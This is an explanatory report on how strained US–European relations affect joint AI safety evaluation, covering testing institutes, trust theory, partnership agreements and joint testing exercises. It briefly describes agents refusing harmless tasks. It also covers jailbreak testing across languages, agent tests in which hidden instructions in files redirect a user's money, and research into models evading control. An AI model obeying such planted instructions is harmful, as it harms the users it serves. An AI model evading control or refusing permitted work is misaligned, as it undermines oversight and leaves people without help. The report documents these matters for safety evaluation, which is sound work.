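# How strained transatlantic trust affects joint AI safety research and evaluation

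## Who tests advanced AI in Europe and the United States, and why relations are strained

Joint AI safety work between Europe and the United States consists mainly of testing advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, comparing the results, and researching how to make the models safer. Most of it concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable available at the time. Government institutes do part of the work, and universities, non-profit groups and AI companies do the rest. Britain opened the first such government institute in November 2023. Since early 2025, relations between the United States and its European allies have worsened over trade, digital regulation, Greenland and Iran, and in 2026 the US government limited foreign access to some of the newest American models.

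### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Suppose testers want to know whether a new model could help someone break into a company's computers. They build a small network disconnected from the internet, leave a known security flaw in it and hide a short line of text on one of the machines. They give the model a command line and tell it to find the text. They run the test twenty times from the same starting point. If the model succeeds fourteen times, they record a score of 70 percent, which they can compare with the score of last year's model or of a human expert on the same network.

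With small changes to the same network, testers can study other questions. If the developer has trained the model to refuse requests to attack computers, testers can measure how much rewording or trickery it takes to get past the refusal. They can also give the model an innocent task and watch whether it breaks into machines that nobody asked it to touch. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studies questions of all these kinds, including how much AI can assist with cyber attacks and whether models can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them.

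A model's test score depends partly on the testers. A model that fails a task may succeed with better tools, better prompts or a hundred attempts instead of twenty, so a low score may mean that the model is weak or that the test wasn't thorough. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the work of drawing out a model's full ability. It takes time and skilled people, and it goes better when the developer switches off the model's safeguards for the testers and answers their questions.

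Developers run such tests themselves, but governments want their own, partly because a company with a product to launch has a stake in the results. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for the institute, argued that governments must develop their own technical expertise to act responsibly in such a new field. Officials also know things that companies mostly do not, such as which steps in building a weapon are hard.

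Pre-release testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before customers can use it, gives the developer time to add safeguards and the government time to warn people. This matters because a release is difficult to undo. If a model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software, for example, hospitals would want to know before attackers have the model.

### The testing bodies and what they can demand

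The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. One of its job advertisements gives a total staff of about 200. The institute is part of a ministry and has no founding statute. It moved to the Cabinet Office when the Prime Minister broke up the science department in July 2026, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

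UK AISI can test unreleased models only if their developers agree. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) explain in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain created the institute but, unlike the EU, chose not to regulate the development of frontier AI. The government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate it but had not done so by mid-2025.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

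Under either name, it is a research unit whose role was designated by the Commerce Secretary. A draft by the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation by law. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* gives no headcount but describes six small teams, none of which was hiring at the end of September 2026. According to the same page, employees must be US citizens, and companies take part in pre-release evaluations voluntarily. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and that these agreements build on earlier partnerships that have since been renegotiated.

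CAISI's duties go well beyond testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and to help secure American dominance of international standards. Europeans who work with CAISI on a test are therefore dealing with an office whose job includes resisting European rules.

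The US AI testing agency may also be losing some independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report in The Information that three of the agency's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers. The Commerce Secretary had invited those advisers to help run the agency about six months earlier.

The EU's AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the EU AI Act of 2024. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom work on model safety. Under the act, developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold for this category. If a developer's documents are not enough, the Commission may demand access to the model and test it.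 Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies that offer a model in the EU must therefore cooperate with the AI Office, but the act does not require a government test before release. The office hires only EU nationals. *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, a paper from the German Marshall Fund think tank, urges it to waive this restriction so that it can recruit more specialists.

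ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises and coordinates. It was set up in 2004, has a permanent mandate under the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 and employs somewhat more than a hundred people. It helps member states prepare for attacks, so it has an interest in models that can find and exploit software flaws. But the Cybersecurity Act gives it no power to make an AI developer hand over a model, so it relies on invitations.

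Nearly all the Western models at issue are American. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have their headquarters in the United States. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, because it began in London in 2010 and still does much of its research there, but Google has owned it since 2014. France's Mistral is the best-known European developer, but its models trail the leaders.

Europe therefore depends on access to American models, while the United States has no comparable dependence on Europe. Besch and Varma (2026) report in *Will American Power in Europe Run Out?* that American firms also hold about 70 percent of Europe's cloud computing market and supply the chips. They argue that Washington could in principle interrupt such services at will, but that this would hurt American companies in their largest foreign market. The EU has some leverage because it can set conditions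 for selling in that market. Britain has less because, as Ritchie and colleagues observe, it lacks both America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets.

### How relations soured

The first open quarrel of the period was about AI. On 11 February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening rules on American technology companies. The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration. Say notes in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that Britain also refused, amid criticism that its government was losing interest in AI safety. On this occasion, Britain's position was closer to that of the United States than to that of the EU.

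The next dispute was over trade. Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April 2025, and that summer the EU accepted a trade deal at Turnberry, Scotland, that critics called lopsided and humiliating. Besch and Varma attribute the EU's restraint to its fear of losing American protection and American help in ending the war in Ukraine.

The deal did not settle the dispute over digital rules. The US government used tariff threats and diplomatic pressure to press for changes to two EU laws: the Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms act against illegal content, and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the biggest platforms treat competitors. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen answered in her State of the Union address, "we set our own standards, we set our own regulations."

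In December 2025 a new US National Security Strategy criticised Europe's "failed focus on regulatory suffocation". On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The other four, two Britons and two Germans, led groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Just Security's *The Transatlantic Dilemma* lists the action against Breton among the measures that intensified European calls for digital independence.

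Just Security nonetheless treats all this as a prelude and dates the real break to January 2026, when Trump pressed to take over Greenland, a territory of Denmark, a NATO ally. He threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including Britain, that had sided with Denmark. The EU threatened in return to use its anti-coercion instrument, a law that allows trade retaliation against political pressure. Markets fell, few Americans supported the plan, and Trump backed off at Davos later that month. In February, the German Chancellor, Friedrich Merz, warned the Munich Security Conference of a "deep rift" across the Atlantic.

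The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 strained relations further. The United States had not consulted its European allies, and several declined to give blanket access to bases and airspace. Trump called NATO a "paper tiger". In April a senior Pentagon official reportedly outlined ways to punish the allies, including expelling Spain from NATO and reconsidering American support for British sovereignty over the Falkland Islands. NATO members still formally restated their commitment to mutual defence at the Ankara summit later in the year.

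### How far trust has fallen

The largest recent survey is by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which interviewed 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026. Pew asked them whether the United States is a reliable partner to their country, a question it had last asked in 2022. Smeltz's *Transatlantic Publics Lose Confidence That Allies Will Help in Event of Attack* gives the European results.

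| Country | Reliable partner, 2022 | Reliable partner, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 82% | 49% |
| Germany | 83% | 39% |
| Netherlands | 88% | 41% |
| Sweden | 83% | 31% |
| Italy | 73% | 34% |
| Spain | 68% | 31% |
| France | 62% | 27% |
| Poland | 85% | 57% |
| Hungary | 59% | 65% |

Trust was probably higher than usual in the 2022 baseline, because Russia had just invaded Ukraine and the allies were unusually united, so some of the fall may have come before Trump returned to office. Polls taken at shorter intervals show the timing more clearly. *Europe's Call for Greater Independence* (2026), a spring survey by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, found that 58 percent of EU citizens mistrusted the United States, up from 54 percent in 2025. By October the figure was 64 percent, according to *Unequal Trust, Shared Interests* (2026), from the foundation's BSt Europe. In European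 Council on Foreign Relations polling across 15 countries, the share calling the United States an ally fell from 22 percent in November 2024 to 11 percent in June 2026, though half of those polled still chose "necessary partner", according to CBS News' *Just 1 in 10 Europeans now view the U.S. as an ally*.

BSt Europe found that 72 percent of Americans consider Europe trustworthy, twice the 36 percent of EU citizens who say the same of the United States. However, Smeltz reports that only 47 percent of Americans expect European allies to defend the United States if it were attacked, down from 62 percent a year earlier. Trust also varies within Europe, with 60 percent of Romanians but only 25 percent of Germans calling the United States trustworthy.

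*Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Germans who said Washington considers the interests of countries like theirs fell from 60 percent in 2023 to 23 percent in 2026. Between 2002 and 2007, around the invasion of Iraq, the figure ranged from 27 to 53 percent. European goodwill largely recovered after Iraq and again after Trump's first term. Majorities in nine of the European countries that Smeltz covers expect relations to improve under a new president. Besch and Varma are more doubtful, because Europe is now spending money on independence that it will not simply write off. They also think a workable relationship depends more on predictability than on the old level of trust.

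These polls measure what the public thinks of a country, mostly with defence and diplomacy in mind. Trust between people who test AI models is narrower. It means being willing to rely on the other side's reports, or on how it will handle what it is given, without checking each time. An engineer in London may think poorly of the White House and still believe a test result from a colleague at NIST. The question is whether the political breakdown has damaged joint testing and research and, where that work has suffered, whether the cause is lost trust or something else, such as export law, commercial secrecy or a change in what Washington wants from the work.

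## What trust does in joint testing, and how to tell whether its loss matters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. In joint testing, a tester may therefore trust a partner institute to score a test honestly but not to keep the test questions secret. A must also believe that B is both willing and able to do X. A developer might refuse to lend a foreign institute its model because it doubts the institute's computer security, even if it has no doubts about the staff's honesty.

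### Goodwill, agreements and checking

Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something more. People rely on an alarm clock, but if it breaks they feel disappointed, not betrayed. The philosopher Annette Baier argued that we trust people when we count on their goodwill, meaning that we expect them to care about us or about what we leave with them. Baier's critics reply that we also trust strangers, whose feelings towards us we know nothing about. Katherine Hawley argued that to trust someone is to believe that they have a commitment to do something and will do it, whatever their motive, be it kindness, professional pride or fear of losing their job.

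Hawley's account fits testing institutes better than Baier's. A developer that gives UK AISI access to a model relies on confidentiality terms and on staff who would ruin their careers by breaking them, and neither safeguard depends on affection between countries. Testers who like and respect each other may still stop relying on each other if they expect their governments to overrule them.

Many political scientists define trust by expected behaviour. Wheeler (2008) describes Andrew Kydd's definition, in which one state trusts another if it believes the other would rather return its cooperation than exploit it. Following the philosopher Martin Hollis, Wheeler objects that trust based on self-interest lasts only until one side can gain by cheating. This is a practical worry for joint testing because CAISI, whose job includes resisting European rules, may have less interest in helping a European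 regulator than it once did, even if nobody doubts its honesty.

Formal agreements can take the place of trust. Stiles, in *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, studied Europe's microstates over several centuries and found that most cooperate without trust, accepting only arrangements with opt-out clauses, expiry dates and a large say in joint decisions. Hoffman, in *Building Trust*, argues that agreements can also produce trust if they guarantee each government a voice and so ease its fear of domination.

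A signed partnership is therefore poor evidence of trust. Keating and Ruzicka (2014), in *Trusting relationships in international politics*, argue that a better sign is a party dropping its precautions or never taking any. The usual indicators, such as how much two states cooperate, would wrongly suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other. In AI testing, a sign of lost trust would be new precautions, such as an institute repeating tests whose results it used to accept, or European governments paying for their own models.

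Verification can also replace trust, though some checking is compatible with it. A tester who reruns one of a partner's results every few months still takes the rest on trust, but one who reruns them all takes none of them on trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* treats it as an open question whether monitoring beyond some threshold rules out trust.

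### Who has to trust whom

Haukkala, van de Wetering and Vuorelma point out in *Trust in International Relations* (2018) that trust between states exists at several levels at once, including between leaders and between administrations. Joint testing adds two more levels, companies and individual researchers.

Governments give each other unpublished test results and classified knowledge about weapons. A government that depends on another country's companies relies on that country not to cut off access. A developer gives a government an unreleased model, sometimes with its safeguards off, along with details that competitors would pay for. The government relies on the developer to hand over the same model it plans to sell. Researchers share unfinished ideas, code and data, and rely on each other not to leak them.

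Researchers can have good relations even when their governments do not. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, although their governments do little together on AI. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner.

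But governments can also interfere in relationships that were working. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to hold new models back from UK AISI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The institute can lose access because of a request like that even if the companies trust it completely.

### From political strain to worse tests

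The argument that political strain damages joint testing has three premises:

1. Joint testing needs things that one side can withhold.
2. Political strain makes withholding likelier.
3. Withholding makes tests later, narrower or less reliable.

One side can withhold early access to the model, a version without safeguards, answers from the developer's engineers, secret knowledge about weapons, and the test questions themselves. Much useful testing needs none of this, because anyone can download an open model or pay to use a released one, and some of the testing software is public. Bucknall and colleagues note that an international network of government institutes ran a pilot exercise with Inspect, which UK AISI built, and Moonshot, which comes from Singapore. But testers who rely on public access can't start before release, and safeguards make it hard for them to tell whether a model can't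 do something or is refusing to. The case that lost trust harms joint testing is therefore strong for pre-release tests of dangerous abilities and weak for most other testing.

When an ally becomes unpredictable, a government has some of the same reasons to withhold these things as it would with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues, whose main example is the United States and China, list four fears that discourage rivals from joint safety research. The work might advance dangerous abilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They also judge evaluations harder to share than safety protocols or research on verification. For example, testers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure, including its weak points, to estimate what an AI model could do to it.

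A government may also withhold access as a bargaining tool. It could fully trust a partner's test reports and still cut off the partner's access to win a concession on tariffs. Strained relations would then have damaged joint testing even though that government had not lost trust in its partner.

Scientists have a long record of working together across hostile borders, which counts against the idea that strain leads to withholding. The best-known case is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet weapons scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions. The two countries had agreed in 1974 to limit the size of their nuclear tests, but a dispute about verification held up ratification. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories came to Geneva in 1987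 to help the diplomats. The two sides decided to settle the dispute by experiment, with one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan. Both teams would bring their own equipment to each explosion, according to the center's *Lab-to-Lab*.

The Nevada test took place on 17 August 1988, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reports that American participants were often surprised at how well the technical teams cooperated. They often mentioned that the Soviets had invited them to bring their own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk and bore a hole to their own specifications. The second explosion was on 14 September. In a statement that day, also in the Reagan Library, the White House said the tests had shown that its preferred method, CORRTEX, was effective and unintrusive.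 CORRTEX works out the size of a blast from how fast the shock wave crushes a buried cable. The two countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. It came out of the thaw after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, and both governments asked for it. Scientists can evidently work together when two distrustful governments want them to, but the transatlantic worry is that a government will stop wanting joint work. The experiment also needed little trust at the start, because each side could check the other's figures against its own. Trust came later, and Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet participant, recalled that the two sides built it step by step. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet delegation in Nevada, thought that getting to know the American physicists mattered more than the monitoring procedures.

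A better objection comes from the early 1960s, long before Gorbachev, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries gained from preventing accidents, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapon secrets. So rivals will sometimes share something that helps both and reveals little. A safety protocol may fit that description, but an unreleased model that is very good at breaking into computers does not. If this is right, strained trust should reduce access to such models well before it stops institutes from exchanging testing methods.

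The harm depends on what is withheld. Without early access, testers report after the model is on sale. Without classified knowledge of weapons, they may leave out the most worrying questions. Without the developer's help, they may score the model too low because they failed to draw out its full abilities. These losses would matter little if another competent body had run the same tests, and CAISI also tests American models before release. But Britain would then have to rely on CAISI's report, and so would depend more on trusting the Americans just as that trust has weakened.

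Verification could solve this problem if it let one government confirm another's results without taking its word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers a rule requiring developers to test how useful a model is for building weapons of mass destruction before they release it widely. To enforce the rule, outsiders would have to establish which model the developer had really trained and then run the tests on that model. The paper describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance: security features inside AI chips, taps on the traffic between chips, sensors that record signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. A full version of any one of them could be enough. However, Baker and colleagues expect that the chip and sensor methods could still be circumvented until research has made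 substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work.

Nuclear inspectors had an easier job because they could measure something physical. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they told missile types apart by their neutron emissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that there is no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes from AI before they occur.

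Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often make up for missing technology. That helps little when a distrustful partner withholds access. Placing outside evaluators inside a company for months would face the same problem, though methods that let outsiders test a model without seeing its contents might avoid part of it.

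### Other explanations for a loss of cooperation

Even if joint testing shrinks while relations are bad, something else may be responsible. The table sets lost political trust beside five other explanations.

| Explanation | How it would reduce joint testing | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost political trust | One government fears that the other will misuse what it shares or break its word | Cuts follow political quarrels, and the countries with the worst quarrels lose most |
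| Commercial secrecy | Developers keep unreleased products away from outsiders | Developers refused before 2025 too, and also refuse American testers |
| Fear of leaks | Each extra copy of a model or test gives thieves another chance | Access depends on an institute's security and returns when security improves |
| Concern about China | Washington writes broad rules to keep technology from China, and allies fall under them | The rules cover nearly all foreigners |
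| Scarce staff | Institutes have no time for joint work | Domestic testing shrinks as well, and joint work recovers after hiring |
| Regulatory conflict | Developers fear that a regulator will use test results against them | The EU loses access while Britain keeps it |

These explanations overlap. A developer that fears leaks from a foreign institute distrusts its competence, but that distrust has nothing to do with the dispute over Greenland. Scarce staff is more clearly separate from distrust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person may decide not to rely on a very busy colleague without distrusting her. CAISI's teams are small, so its partners could well decide not to rely on it for the same reason.

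### Evidence that could separate them

Dates are the simplest evidence. The sharpest political break came in January 2026, so a refusal in 2024 needs some other explanation. On 9 September 2026, Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI. News of the White House request came sixteen days later. This hints that the company had its own reasons, but the White House may have made the request well before the press heard of it. Dates also can't show whether a restriction imposed in 2026 resulted from the political break or from Washington's alarm about models that could aid cyberattacks, because both date from that year.

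Comparing Britain with the EU helps because they share only some of their disputes with the US. Trump threatened both Britain and EU members over Greenland, but only the EU can fine American developers under an AI law. If regulation is the cause, the EU should lose more joint testing than Britain. If both lose the same amount, the cause is more likely to be something they have in common, such as general export rules or the political break, and the next step would be to check how allies outside Europe fared. The comparison is rough, partly because UK AISI has more people who test models than the AI Office does.

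Americans also had trouble getting access to Anthropic's Mythos, so distrust of Europe could explain only any extra delay for Europeans. In June 2026 Washington blocked the model, which it feared could aid cyberattacks, and about two weeks later it allowed Anthropic to supply some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Shortly before the block, Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) reported that technology leaders in US agencies had no clear direction on how to get and use the model.

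Policy reversals can help show whether distrust caused a cut in access, because governments can withdraw an order in a day, while trust between countries usually takes much longer to recover. If access returns within weeks and relations are as bad as before, distrust probably did not cause the cut. If it returns after an institute improves its security, fear of leaks becomes the more likely cause, and if it returns after a trade concession, bargaining does. Even when access is restored, the interruption may itself have reduced trust and made later cooperation harder. Europeans who have lost a model at short notice have good reason to take precautions against losing the next one, and by Keating and Ruzicka's test those precautions would mark a real loss of trust.

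## Partnerships between government AI institutes

The American, British and EU testing bodies have announced several voluntary partnerships since 2024. Each could stop cooperating at any time without breaking the law. Comparing the texts of these agreements with the joint work that followed shows how much each side got of what it originally wanted from the other.

### The agreements of 2024

The United States and Britain signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, five months after announcing their institutes. According to the summary in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes "intend" to develop a shared approach to evaluations, do technical research together, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The U.S. Department of Commerce went further in *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science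 of AI Safety*, announcing that the institutes would "work seamlessly with each other".

The institutes also intended to share information on all their activities, but only as far as national laws and their contracts allowed. So if a developer's contract with UK AISI forbids passing on results, the memorandum gives the US institute no right to see them.

That year the two institutes went beyond the memorandum, which had mentioned only a test on a public model. They jointly evaluated two commercial models that the companies had given them access to before release. They published their evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and their evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December. Both evaluations covered biology, cyber attacks and software development, and the one on Claude also tested the model's safeguards.

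The EU's link with the US institute was looser. In April 2024, the two sides agreed to set up a dialogue between the AI Office and the US institute at a Leuven meeting of the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for EU and US ministers, according to Akin's *The EU and US Agree to Increase Cooperation* (2024). A Commission spokesperson told the news service Science|Business (2024) that the dialogue would cover benchmarks, potential risks and future technological trends.

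NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024) lists the topics of the first session, held in Washington on 11 July 2024, as watermarking (marking AI-generated content so that people can recognise it), government computing infrastructure, and AI for the good of society, in particular weather modelling. The two offices expressed interest in promoting watermarking tools and exchanging scientific knowledge, but they announced no plan to test a model together. Britain, which already had a working partnership with the Americans to test models, therefore had more to lose than the EU when relations soured.

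The widest arrangement is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. At the launch, they signed a mission statement and reviewed a first joint test, and more than $11 million went to research on AI-generated content (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*). In practice, members have chosen whether to take part in each joint exercise and how much to contribute.

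### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Britain and the United States renewed their partnership in September 2025 as part of a much larger agreement on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* between the two governments lists eight areas of cooperation on AI. Cooperation between the institutes is the last item, after research programmes, space and the promotion of American and British AI exports.

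Under the Technology Prosperity Deal, CAISI and UK AISI are to pursue "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". They would work towards best practices in measuring AI models and developing standards for them, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. The commitment to exchange staff is firmer than in 2024, when the institutes planned only to explore the idea, but the clause doesn't mention joint tests or safety. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership.

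The deal creates no legal obligations and commits no money. Either government can leave with written notice, normally 180 days. The deal also takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025, so cooperation on AI testing came to depend partly on trade talks covering food and steel.

Washington suspended the deal three months later. British officials said the suspension followed American demands for concessions in other areas of trade, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) mentions American frustration with British rules on food and industrial goods. ITPro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal’ with US hits rocky ground* adds Britain's 2 percent tax on large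 digital companies' revenues, its Online Safety Act, and barriers to trade in cars, medicines and steel.

The deal has only partly revived since. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that talks restarted in February 2026 but that the two governments still disagreed about the digital tax and online safety rules in late October. Washington has threatened 100 percent tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes, and the new British government has said it is willing to discuss Britain's tax. Companies have abandoned some of the investments they announced alongside the deal.

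None of the reported grievances concerned UK AISI's competence or its handling of secrets, so the suspension looks like trade bargaining. It affected the institutes because they were part of a trade-linked package. The suspension did not cancel the 2024 memorandum, since the deal leaves existing agreements unchanged. The institutes could keep working together if both governments let them.

The US government has also continued to make AI agreements with Britain. In September 2026 the two governments announced a partnership between the British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) describes work on autonomous systems that both countries' forces could use together. Two days after that article, the press reported the White House's request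 to keep new models from UK AISI. American officials probably see a direct benefit in shared military systems and less benefit in letting a foreign institute test American products, which would explain both decisions better than a general distrust of Britain.

### The joint testing exercises

The Network has published three joint exercises. In all three, the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test together, and the models' scores mattered less.

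#### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot between October and November 2024, with weekly meetings and some input from other members. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes three public benchmarks: GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems; SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text; and MMMLU, which tests a model in fourteen languages. The members acknowledged that the first two were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but this did not matter for a trial of the process.

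On the mathematics problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model still scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test, compared with 96.4 percent in the United States' and 94.8 percent in Britain's. The teams exchanged code and records of the model's answers, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer and how much they allowed the model to write. After they fixed this, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2 percent.

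The reading test produced a wider gap. The Americans spent extra time improving their prompts, asked the model to reason before answering, and got a score of 82.7 out of 100. Singapore used simpler instructions with four examples and got 77.5. Britain used simple instructions with no examples and got 73.3. All three tested the same model and no bug was involved, so the difference of almost ten points came from the effort the testers put into elicitation.

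Only the Americans ran the fourteen-language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers had given it worked examples only in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

#### Ten languages and a hacking test

The Network followed that suggestion in its next exercise, which it presented in Paris in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led the work on languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, and used them to test two downloadable models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2. The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring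 its rules.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found on average 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's, but does not identify which model received which score. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, though within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages.

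The exercise also tested whether another AI model could mark the answers. Its marks differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15 percent in Telugu and 8.3 percent in French. The most common disagreement was that the AI marker accepted answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The model being tested explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI marker accepted this answer, but the human reviewer did not.

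People in different countries could also disagree about what counted as harm. Canada's reviewers, who handled Cantonese, pointed out that a prompt meant to test respect for copyright involved T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Its copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so helping to copy it there would be legal.

Britain led a separate strand on cybersecurity, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and on 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. France therefore let a partner use test material it could have kept private. This time the institutes agreed on prompts and software beforehand and spent less time reconciling results than in the pilot. The United States, the European Commission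 and others contributed to the analysis.

#### Agents, without the United States

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, from July 2025, which tested agents. Agents are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task.

Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to somebody else. The tools were simulated, so the agents' actions had no real effects.

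The larger model behaved safely on 46 percent of tasks on average and the smaller one on 23 percent. Both figures are well below those for ordinary conversation in the previous exercise, although the models and tasks were different. They also overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or lacked the skill to finish it. Such failures were common, at about 30 percent in English. The AI markers also did worse, disagreeing with humans on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the marker and the language. They were usually more lenient than the humans.

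For the cybersecurity strand, UK AISI, the AI Office and Australia ran two openly available models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier tasks. They changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the score. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect, while making the output more random lowered only one model's score. One model used up its whole text allowance on about 81 percent of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the allowance barely improved its success rate because it wasted most of the text it had.

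Although the Americans were absent, the exercise used a version of Cybench, with its agents, that CAISI had written and published. Once a testing method is public, partners can use it whether or not its developers take part.

#### Who did the work

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) uses the published reports to record what each member did. The table gives its findings for the transatlantic members.

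| Exercise | United States | Britain | EU AI Office | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Co-led and ran tests | Co-led and ran tests | Role not documented | Role not documented |
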